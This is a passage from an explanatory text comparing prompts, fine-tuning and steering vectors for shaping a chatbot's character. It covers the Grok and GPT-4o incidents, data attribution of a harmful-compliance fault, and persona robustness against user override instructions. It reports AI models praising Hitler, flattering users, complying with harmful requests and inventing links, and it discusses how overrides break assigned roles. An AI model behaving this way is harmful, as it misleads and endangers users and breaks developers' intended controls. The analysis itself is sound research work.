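Because a prompt is quick to change, it is quick to get wrong as well as to correct. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI had not authorised it. Grok kept talking about "white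 genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

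Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code brought a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. The checks xAI promised in May were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but they evidently did not stop a code update from changing the instructions the model received.

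xAI removed the old instructions, but people had already read the posts. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. Some users had also grown attached to the offensive version: Engadget describes people criticising the fix and asking for "MechaHitler" back. Training creates the same problems, plus one that prompts don't have. If a developer publishes a fine-tuned model's weights, other people can keep their copies whatever the developer later withdraws.

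Reviewing everything that affects the live product, including the code that assembles the prompt, is a better protection than relying on training to be slow. Someone has to assemble data, start a run and decide to release the result, and a colleague may object at each step. But the flawed GPT-4o update went through all those steps and several rounds of testing. And once a bad fine-tune exists, anyone who controls which model the product uses can put it live as quickly as a bad prompt.

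Careful review uses up some of the time that prompting saves. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, after one of a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent fall in performance.

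Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a trial period and a gradual release. Writing the prompt still takes little effort, but a change no longer goes live in minutes. A change that is easy to reverse may also not be reversed quickly. The same report describes a default setting that reduced how long the model thought before answering. Anthropic could have changed it back at any time but took 34 days to decide to do so.

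### Reading a prompt and predicting its effect

Inspection can mean finding out what a developer intended or what the model will do. Prompts are very good for showing what the developer intended. Any reviewer who had read the change of 14 May would presumably have seen that it instructed the model to give a political answer.

Reading a prompt is much less helpful for working out how each line affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's staff could read the line about word limits, but they found the damage only by removing lines one at a time and testing what happened (ablation). xAI also needed ablations to find out which of Grok's old instructions had caused the trouble. One of them asked Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, an instruction few reviewers would have stopped.

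A readable prompt can lead people to the wrong explanation. During the GPT-4o incident, an OpenAI employee wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared a leaked copy of the old prompt with the new one. The old prompt had an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one had an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the phrase about the vibe wasn't to blame, although the comparison had made it seem the obvious cause. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt long before the problem began.

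A steering vector is harder to read than a prompt because it is a list of thousands of numbers. The developer can still read the texts that produced it, and can measure its effect by raising $\alpha$ in steps and recording how often the behaviour appears. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, plotted this relationship for a vector that makes models refuse requests. The vector had less effect after they trained the models with steering switched on. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to measure its steering vectors again.

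People outside a company often can't read the prompt at all. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024 (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). It still does, but for current models Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. xAI keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub, but it was updating the collection by hand, and when Willison looked there after the July incident for the line about political correctness, it wasn't in the published history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*).

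People discovered the goblin instruction because OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool, and OpenAI has since given users a command that removes the instruction. ChatGPT's users have less information. When the chatbot began swearing in August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described a suspected link with OpenAI's newly updated guidelines for model behaviour, but couldn't establish whether the company had intended the change.

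Developers can read their own prompts, but the Grok case suggests that the prompt in a company's files may differ from what its software sends to the model. An audit therefore needs a log of the full text sent for each reply.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A fine-tuned model's weights are unreadable. People can read the examples used to train it, but the number of examples makes this difficult. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained its OLMo 2 model with DPO on 378,341 pairs of responses. At a minute per pair, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read them.

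In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault in OLMo 2 to part of that data. The model refused harmful requests when they came alone, but complied 7 to 8 per cent of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it almost never complied even with such an instruction. Standard safety tests would probably miss this fault, because they usually pose the harmful request alone.

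Their method compares the change in the model with the change that each training pair encourages. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the average activation at one layer while the model, as it was before DPO, processes prompt $x$ and response $y$. If the model answered $x$ with $y_0$ before DPO and with $y_1$ afterwards, the change in behaviour is

$$v_b=\bar h(x,y_1)-\bar h(x,y_0)$$

A training pair with prompt $x_d$, preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ pushes the model in the direction

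$$v_d=\bar h(x_d,y_w)-\bar h(x_d,y_l)$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_b\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushed the model towards the fault, and a negative score means it pushed the model away from it. Xiao and Aranguri averaged $v_b$ over 150 prompts that triggered the fault, then ranked all the training pairs by score.

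In some of the suspect pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had produced its pairs automatically by collecting answers from 20 models, having GPT-4o grade them, and taking the best-graded answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o had evidently given some harmful answers the highest grade.

To test whether these pairs caused the fault, the researchers retrained the model on altered data. Removing 30,000 high-ranking pairs, about 8 per cent of the total, cut harmful compliance by 63 per cent. Keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it by 78 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the pairs caused the fault, though some of it remained. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having another language model judge every pair, but each test of it required a full DPO run.

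Xiao and Aranguri found the fault without having to suspect it first. They computed these scores for a random sample of user prompts and training pairs, then grouped the ones that behaved alike. For a developer worried about false passes, this method may be more useful than another test for a known problem.

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to predict such faults before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, mainly in Dolci, a later Ai2 data set. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then trained a model on the data and compared the predictions with the result. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the model changed for concepts measured across the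 whole data set, and 58 per cent for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt.

The predictions included a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the trained model showed. Others were behaviours few people would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a model that praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, and one that learned to offer links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so it has an interest in their success, but its paper reports the failures openly. The researchers tried to suppress four of the narrower behaviours, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. In one case, they filtered the relevant examples out of the preference data and the behaviour still grew, apparently because the earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained many more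 of them.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* raises a more basic doubt about whether a model's general character can be traced to particular training examples. Using a small version of Ai2's supervised fine-tuning, the researchers scored each of 25,000 training examples for its likely contribution to a behaviour, removed the top scorers and retrained the model. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples, though refusal was the main exception. The researchers' best guess is that no small set of examples teaches these behaviours, and that almost any such training shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that includes them. That would fit the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that chat training picks out a character the model already has. If so, a developer may be able to trace a specific fault, such as compliance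 with harmful requests, to particular examples, but not a general trait such as warmth or wordiness.

All of this depended on unusual access. Ai2 (2026) stresses that Goodfire could do the work because Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate model versions. Outsiders can't repeat the work on GPT-4o or Grok.

A developer with a modest fine-tune is in a better position, because they own the data and there isn't much of it. At a minute each, 500 examples take a little over eight hours to read. A language model could screen them for less than a dollar at the price Xiao and Aranguri give, though in their tests such a judge identified the responsible pairs less well than the activation method did. The developer can also leave out a suspicious group of examples and retrain, which would cost about $2 per supervised run at the GPT-4.1 mini prices given earlier. For a fine-tune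 of this size, the prompt's advantage is mostly speed, because the developer can test removing a line at once but has to wait for a training run to test removing examples.

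## How well prompts, examples and steering produce a trait in ordinary use

The easiest way to test whether prompts, examples and steering are often enough is a short conversation with a cooperative user. A method that fails there is unlikely to do better under pressure. To succeed, it must produce the trait in a reply that still answers the user. An assistant that responds to every business plan with the same stern lecture about debt shows some candour, but gives little help to someone opening a café.

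### Examples in place of training

During 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a few in-context examples could fully replace chat training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared base models, which have been trained only on raw text, with the chat models built from them. At most points in a reply, both kinds of model had the same most likely next token. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. This suggested that a prompt might have the same effect as chat training, so Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three fixed sample exchanges, a method they called URIAL. On the paper's own test set, the prompted base models matched or beat some chat-trained ones.

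Zhao and colleagues (2024) responded in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* with evidence that URIAL still fell short of fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of conversation, especially with strong base models. Carefully chosen extra examples narrowed the gap. When little data was available, putting it in the prompt was a reasonable alternative to training on it. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. At that scale, examples could overcome tendencies from a model's initial training that a few examples could not, and they performed comparably to fine-tuning.

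A developer who wants a candid model has an easier job than these researchers had, because the model has already had chat training and only needs a change of character. If chat training mostly adjusts style, examples should work well for setting a tone. They may work less well for instilling a disposition, because three frank replies about poems and job applications don't show how frank the model should be about a eulogy.

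OpenAI's Icelandic test compared the two methods on a chat model, but the task had right answers, and fine-tuning used 997 more examples. The controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 discussed next prompt with written instructions, so they don't show how much a few good examples would add.

### How to build a steering vector

To steer a model, a developer first needs a vector that represents the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe a common way to obtain one, which they took from earlier work on "persona vectors". For candour it would go like this:

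1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for candour and the other discourages it. The same model writes 40 questions likely to bring out the difference, such as requests for feedback.
2. The model the developer wants to steer answers 20 of the questions under each prompt. While it writes, software records its activations.
3. The developer averages the activations from the candid replies and subtracts the average from the flattering ones.
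4. The developer removes the prompts, adds the resulting vector while the model generates text, and tries several strengths on the other 20 questions.

In symbols, let $R^+$ be the set of candid replies, $R^-$ the set of flattering ones, and $\bar h_\ell(r)$ the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of reply $r$. The steering vector for that layer is

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|R^+|}\sum_{r\in R^+}\bar h_\ell(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|R^-|}\sum_{r\in R^-}\bar h_\ell(r)$$

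As before, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the software adds this vector. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the trait.

Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely cancels topic and grammar, but other differences between the sets remain in the vector. If the candid replies also happen to be shorter, the vector will tend to shorten replies.

This recipe makes steering depend on prompting. If no prompt can make the model candid, the two averages will differ in something other than candour. Steering looks more promising when a prompt works a little, because the developer can strengthen a weak effect by raising $\alpha$.

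Feng and colleagues built steering vectors for ten personality traits and had another model score the steered replies for each trait from 0 to 100. Nervousness scored 13.0 without steering, 45.6 at a steering strength of $\alpha=1$ and 96.8 at $\alpha=2$. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 over the same range, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. Dependability started at 93.5 and barely changed, because the default persona was already dependable. The effect of steering therefore depends on how the trait relates to the model's earlier training.

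### Which traits steering can produce

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. They built each steering vector from five prompts for the behaviour and five against it, with 20 questions each, and added it at layer 15. The competing prompt was only "You are" and a description of the persona, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

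| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for instance, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

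Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A constant push in one direction can produce neuroticism because that trait affects how a model says almost anything. Playing Marie Curie also requires particular facts at particular moments, which steering doesn't supply. The model evidently has those facts, since it scored 89.1 when a prompt named the person. On this account, a name in the context lets the model retrieve the facts it needs, while a vector only makes its replies vaguely more Curie-like. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer and acknowledge that other layers might suit the behaviours that failed.

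On this evidence, candour is a good candidate for steering. Sycophancy was among the behaviours that steering increased most, compared with prompting. Hallucination, meaning made-up information, rose by more than 60 points. Prompts may do poorly on such behaviours partly because chat training teaches models not to flatter or deceive on request, which would make steering look stronger by comparison. The developer of the café assistant also wants to reduce sycophancy, and steering may not work equally well in both directions. When Feng and colleagues steered towards compassion with $\alpha=1$, the score rose by 5 points, but steering away from it by the same amount lowered the score by 19.

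Success also depends on whether replies stay coherent and relevant to the question, which the trait scores don't measure. Bas and Novak varied the strength of steering from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression rose at first, peaked, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout that range. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was an OpenAI model. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted models.

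Those averages probably understate how well steering would work for a careful developer. The paper doesn't report the steering strengths behind them, and if they include the highest strengths, they include replies from settings a careful developer wouldn't use. The favourable scores are uncertain for the same reason. The 90.8 for personality may partly reflect replies that are full of worry but never answer the question, since a judge that scores only neuroticism can rate such replies highly.

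Developers can't tell beforehand which vectors will work, so they have to build each one, try it at several strengths and read the results. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well the positive and negative examples separated and how well steering performed (correlation −0.045). More examples did help. For their vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the replies degraded.

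### Adding fine-tuning to the comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested prompting, steering and fine-tuning together, and combined the trait and the quality of the answer in one score. They took 500 concepts for each of four test sets and asked two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, to respond to ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

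$$S=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c}+\dfrac{1}{i}+\dfrac{1}{f}}$$

with $S=0$ if any of the three is 0. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing, and one that half follows the instruction scores 1.5 out of 2.

The prompt came from another language model, which wrote an instruction for each concept. The fine-tuning methods learned from 72 example replies per concept. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best for each concept on half of the test instructions, and measured it on the other half. Averaging their results for each model gives:

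| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small module that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SFT of all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector found by training) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompting and fine-tuning performed similarly on the smaller model, but prompting was well ahead on the larger one, because the larger model made much better use of the prompt while fine-tuning improved little or not at all. If that trend continues, prompting should do even better on the much larger models that companies sell today, though these experiments can't confirm it. Ordinary steering, described in the recipe above, did far worse than both.

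*AxBench* is strong evidence that a prompt can beat a quick fine-tune, but weaker evidence that it beats a good one. The 72 examples are fewer than the 100 to 500 that Google recommends as a minimum, and the researchers ran full SFT on only 20 concepts per test set. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists later results on part of the benchmark. A better training objective raised LoRA's score to 0.79 on the smaller model, above the prompt's 0.73. On the larger model, LoRA with the same objective scored only 0.63, compared with 1.08 for the prompt.

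The concepts also differ from most of what developers mean by character. One is the Golden Gate Bridge, and many others are narrow patterns of words. Getting a model to mention a bridge is more like enforcing a rule than instilling a disposition, and prompts may be particularly good at that kind of task.

A test of personality gave closer results. Feng and colleagues compared methods on PersonalityBench, which poses about 90 situational questions for each of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use. With Llama 3 8B, the average scores were:

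| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT with a LoRA adapter | 9.61 |
| Steering with persona vectors | 9.60 |
| Prompt with a description of the trait | 9.43 |
| Prompt with a single adjective | 8.39 |
| An older steering method | 8.20 |

Fine-tuning scored 1.22 points higher than the one-adjective prompt, but a paragraph of description achieved 1.04 points of that gain without any training. The one-adjective prompt scored 9.72 for agreeableness but only 6.31 for openness, perhaps because "open" is a less specific instruction. "Be candid" could fail for the same reason, so a developer should try describing candour in more detail before deciding that prompting can't produce it.

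The top scores are too close to show which method is best. Feng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the upper bound, but their vectors beat it on neuroticism and openness, and the better prompt beat it on neuroticism. They also designed the steering method that did best, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Measuring steering at equal coherence

Steering produced personality traits about as well as prompting in one study and about as well as fine-tuning in another, but it did much worse than both on *AxBench*. This is probably partly because *AxBench* penalises replies that ignore the question, whereas the personality scores measured the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte removed that difference by adjusting the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and then measured evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

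| Model | Ordinary steering | Prompt | Steering trained to imitate the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 71.6 | 83.9 |

Ordinary steering produced much less of the trait than prompting did when its replies had to be equally coherent. When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to drop to 80 out of 100, steering's trait scores rose to between 46 and 75. Much of what ordinary steering achieves elsewhere may therefore come with a loss of coherence. This result deserves more weight than the high personality scores, because a product needs replies that both show the trait and answer the question.

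The last column shows that ordinary steering can be improved. To improve it, Heyman and Vandeputte first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took a reply the model had written under a prompt asking for sycophancy and ran it through the model with and without that prompt. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect. This effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push at every token.

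Their method lets the strength depend on the activation itself. For token $i$ the software computes

$$h_i' = h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h_i+b)\,v$$

where $w$ is a list of numbers, $b$ a single number and $v$ the direction of the push. If $w\cdot h_i+b$ is negative, the token gets no push at all. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ to bring the activations as close as possible to those the prompt would have produced. The version in the table does this at every layer. It learns only from replies in which the prompt succeeded, which may be how it can do better than the prompt it imitates.

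The variation from token to token mattered less than the theory suggests. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant push at every layer, it scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 on the three models, which was close to the full method and better on one model. A trained constant push at a single layer scored only about 50 to 57, so most of the improvement came from steering at every layer.

Imitation worked less well for rules about format. On a test of instructions such as how to lay out a reply, the all-layer version that did best scored between 61 and 72 per cent on four models, while prompts scored between 62 and 86. Unlike a prompt, a single vector can't specify details such as the number of sections. On instructions without such details, this version beat prompting on three of the four models. This fits the earlier distinction between kinds of wish, since steering can make a model franker but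 has trouble making it name exactly two weaknesses.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved steering with features from sparse autoencoders, which had averaged only 0.17 on *AxBench*. They suspected that the features had poor labels, so they relabelled them by matching them with the tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange forums. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but still below prompting.

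That comparison is somewhat biased in steering's favour. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag, whereas a developer has to start from the trait the product needs. The LoRA score also came from the original concepts, and the new ones may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers don't recommend the method for products. They call it "an exercise in controlled damage", useful mainly for checking what a feature means. They also observe that comparing steering with prompts can seem unfair, because the models were already trained to follow instructions. For a developer, that is a reason to use prompts, since the models' makers have already done the training.

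### Turning up the strength of a prompt

A prompt sometimes moves a model in the right direction without moving it far enough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen it by contrastive decoding. At each step the software runs the model twice, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the model would normally convert directly into a probability. Let $z^{s}$ be the scores under the developer's prompt and $z^{d}$ the scores under the default. The software picks the next token from

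$$p_\gamma=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z^{s}+\gamma\,(z^{s}-z^{d})\big)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma=0$, this is ordinary prompting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the café assistant is choosing between "inspiring" and "risky". The default prompt gives them scores of 4 and 1, and the candid prompt gives them 3 and 2. The candid prompt cuts the lead of "inspiring" from three points to one, but that still makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "risky". With $\gamma=1$, "inspiring" drops to $3+(3-4)=2$ and "risky" rises to $2+(2-1)=3$, so "risky" is now 2.7 times as likely. With $\gamma=2$, the scores are 1 and 4, and "risky" is about 20 times as likely.

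Dong and colleagues tested this on five models with public weights and found that ordinary prompts did worst when they conflicted with the default persona. Qwen2.5 14B got 91 per cent of school maths problems right when told to answer as a student who was bad at maths, and 92.5 per cent when told to answer as one who was good at it. With $\gamma=2$, the weak student's score fell to 11 per cent. The prompt alone worked much better on some other models, and OLMo 3.1 32B scored 19 per cent as the weak student without further help.

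With the extra strength of $\gamma=2$, Qwen's good student also got worse, dropping to 75.5 per cent. In another test, Dong and colleagues told models to handle only one subject and refuse everything else. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18 per cent of off-topic questions with an ordinary prompt and 81 per cent with $\gamma=2$, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99 to 44 per cent. The paper describes acceptance as stable, but its own figures for this version of the method contradict that.

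Replacing the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour largely solved that problem. The second prompt now described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At a strength of 3, Llama refused 63 per cent of off-topic questions and still accepted 96 per cent of legitimate ones. For the café assistant, the second prompt would describe a flatterer, so that the software suppresses flattery and leaves the rest of the default persona unchanged.

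Contrastive decoding helped less with ordinary instructions, where the prompt and the default persona agree. At $\gamma=1$, accuracy on a standard instruction-following test rose by 8.5 points for Llama and by 1 to 2.5 points for the other four models. Dong and colleagues put the average gain at 5.2 points, but the scores in their main table give an average of about 3. At $\gamma=2$, all five models did worse than at $\gamma=1$, at least four of them by 3 points or more.

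In the same study, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B five versions of the same instructions, and its accuracy ranged from 57 to 64 per cent depending on the wording. With contrastive decoding at $\gamma=1$, it ranged from 65 to 69 per cent. A developer who can't use contrastive decoding could get a similar gain by testing several phrasings of a weak prompt.

Candour probably lies between these cases. It conflicts with a habit of flattery but, unlike pretending to be bad at maths, it is still a way of being helpful, so a clear prompt has a fair chance of producing it. A developer whose prompt only half works could strengthen its effect a little. Dong and colleagues suggest that strengths between 0.5 and 1 are a safe place to start. The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computing for each reply and requires access to the full list of scores at every step.

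### Where steering belongs in the order

The evidence supports trying steering after prompting and before training only in some cases. For a developer who already runs the model, the rule for trying another prompt also applies to steering. Steering is worth trying if its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the cost of fine-tuning, which is 10 per cent with the earlier invented costs of 5 for steering and 50 for fine-tuning.

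Whether steering reaches 10 per cent depends on why the prompt failed. If the prompt produced some candour but too little, steering in the same direction might supply the rest. If the model couldn't play a historical figure convincingly from a prompt, Bas and Novak's results suggest that steering would do worse, and the developer should go straight to training. The same applies to rules with numbers or conditions in them. If no prompt produced the trait, there is nothing to build a steering vector from using the usual method.

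Steering may be more useful alongside a prompt than in place of one. Heyman and Vandeputte combined the two on their format test, using a single-layer version of their method. Accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent on Phi-3 mini and from 86 to 93 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. The other two models gained 16 and 24 points. Coherence fell by up to 6 points, but hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B. If the replies get worse, a developer can turn the vector off and keep the prompt.

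The imitation method is harder to count as a low-effort change, because it needs a prompt that already works, about 1,000 sample replies per trait before filtering, a judge to filter them and a training run. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the all-layer version learns about 262,000 numbers. That is small even for a LoRA adapter, but preparing the data and checking the results take about as much work as they would for an adapter. The method belongs alongside fine-tuning, as an option for developers who want to adjust the strength of a trait after training.

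Steering also needs a new vector for each model, since a vector describes a direction in one model's activations. Prompts have a milder version of this problem. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much changing one attribute of a persona, such as its tolerance of risk, shifted a model's choice between two answers, for 57 attributes in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The shifts measured in one model poorly predicted those in another. In all six models they tested, rewording the prompt also changed the shifts enough that new measurements predicted the model's choices better than the old ones did.

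## Whether an assigned character survives contrary instructions

Most of these tests used cooperative users, so they don't answer the main objection to prompting, which is that a user can override the system prompt. An override is a later instruction that makes the model drop an assigned persona or rule. It can work because the system prompt shares the context with everything the user types after it. If $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ the user's message, the model answers according to $p_\theta(y\mid s,u)$, and nothing in that expression gives $s$ priority over $u$. The software usually puts markers around each message to show where it came from, but these are also tokens, and they give the system prompt priority only if training has taught the model to treat the text between them differently. No message can switch off a steering vector or restore the weights from before fine-tuning, although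 it may counteract their effects.

Some overrides are legitimate requests for another style. If somebody shows the café assistant a business plan and adds, "Please be gentle, I've had a terrible week," the assistant should soften its wording and still mention the rent. Another user might displace the persona by accident, by asking for an upbeat summary to send to investors. They never asked the assistant to hide anything, but it may leave out the rent because an upbeat tone conflicts with candour. An adversary tries to break the persona on purpose, perhaps to publish an absurd endorsement.

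The developer wants the assistant to adapt its tone for the tired user but remain candid in all three cases. A single robustness score can't measure this because it counts every departure from the persona as a failure.

### Prompted, steered and trained personas under the same instructions

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) compared all three ways of assigning a persona on three open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The 11 personas included sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, sycophantic and malicious assistants. The closest to the candid café assistant is "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first.

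For each persona the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. They then trained each model in two stages, using LoRA adapters:

1. **Distillation.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The training data left out the system prompt, so the small model learned to show the persona without one.
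2. **Introspection.** The distilled model wrote 10,000 replies to ten requests to reflect on its own character, such as a request for a long biography of itself. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, each ten turns long. The researchers used these 12,000 transcripts for SFT, hoping to teach details of the character that the constitution didn't mention.

To see how training had changed the models' preferences, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. A judge model inferred the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies, the researchers ranked about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" persona, so the models had moved towards the same character.

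For the main test, the researchers took 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop the role. They repeated this for all eight instructions, every persona and four methods: a system prompt containing the constitution, steering, distillation alone, and the full training. A classifier, trained on replies written without these instructions, then guessed which of the 11 personas each reply showed. Its score for a persona is the F1 score,

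$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of replies labelled with the persona that really belonged to it, and $R$ is the share of the persona's replies that the classifier recognised. Random guessing among 11 equally common personas would score about 0.09.

Prompted personas were the easiest to break, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Trained personas were the most robust on average, and the full training did better than distillation alone.

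### What the eight instructions asked for

Several of the instructions are ordinary requests about style. For example, a user might reasonably ask a sarcastic or poetic assistant, "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A model that keeps rhyming after this request scores well for robustness, but it has ignored a legitimate user. If a persona is mainly a tone, a developer could want the model to drop it when a user asks, which is what the prompted model is marked down for doing.

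Besides that request for a neutral tone, five of the eight instructions ask the model to answer naturally, normally or in a way that is true to itself. A prompted model that follows them returns to its default persona. Training has changed that default, so a trained model can follow the same instructions and still sound sarcastic. Maiya and colleagues intended this as a test of whether training had replaced the model's default assistant persona, and it apparently had. But staying sarcastic while following these instructions is different from resisting a contrary instruction, and the averages over all eight instructions don't separate the two.

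The choice of models also put the prompted personas at a disadvantage. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a system prompt and a user message that contradicted each other, for example by asking for different output formats. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of trials, the lowest share of the eight. Both it and Qwen 2.5 7B gave an instruction less weight in the system prompt than would be predicted from how they handled the same two instructions in a single user message. The template for Gemma 3 27B has no separate place for a system prompt and joins it to the user's message. If the smaller Gemma 3 works the same way, all three models that Maiya and colleagues used were poor choices for anyone relying on a system prompt.

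A weak system prompt doesn't explain why the trained personas survived. If these models follow users so readily, the trained personas should have weakened too, at least under the instructions that asked for a neutral style. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training makes a persona harder to remove from small models of that generation. It is weaker evidence about how easily users can remove a prompted persona from a model trained to prioritise the system prompt over user instructions.

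### A reply already out of character

Maiya and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer to displacing a persona by accident. The original model, with its default persona, answered the first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model answered. The trained model's context contained an example of the ordinary assistant, but no instruction to drop its own persona.

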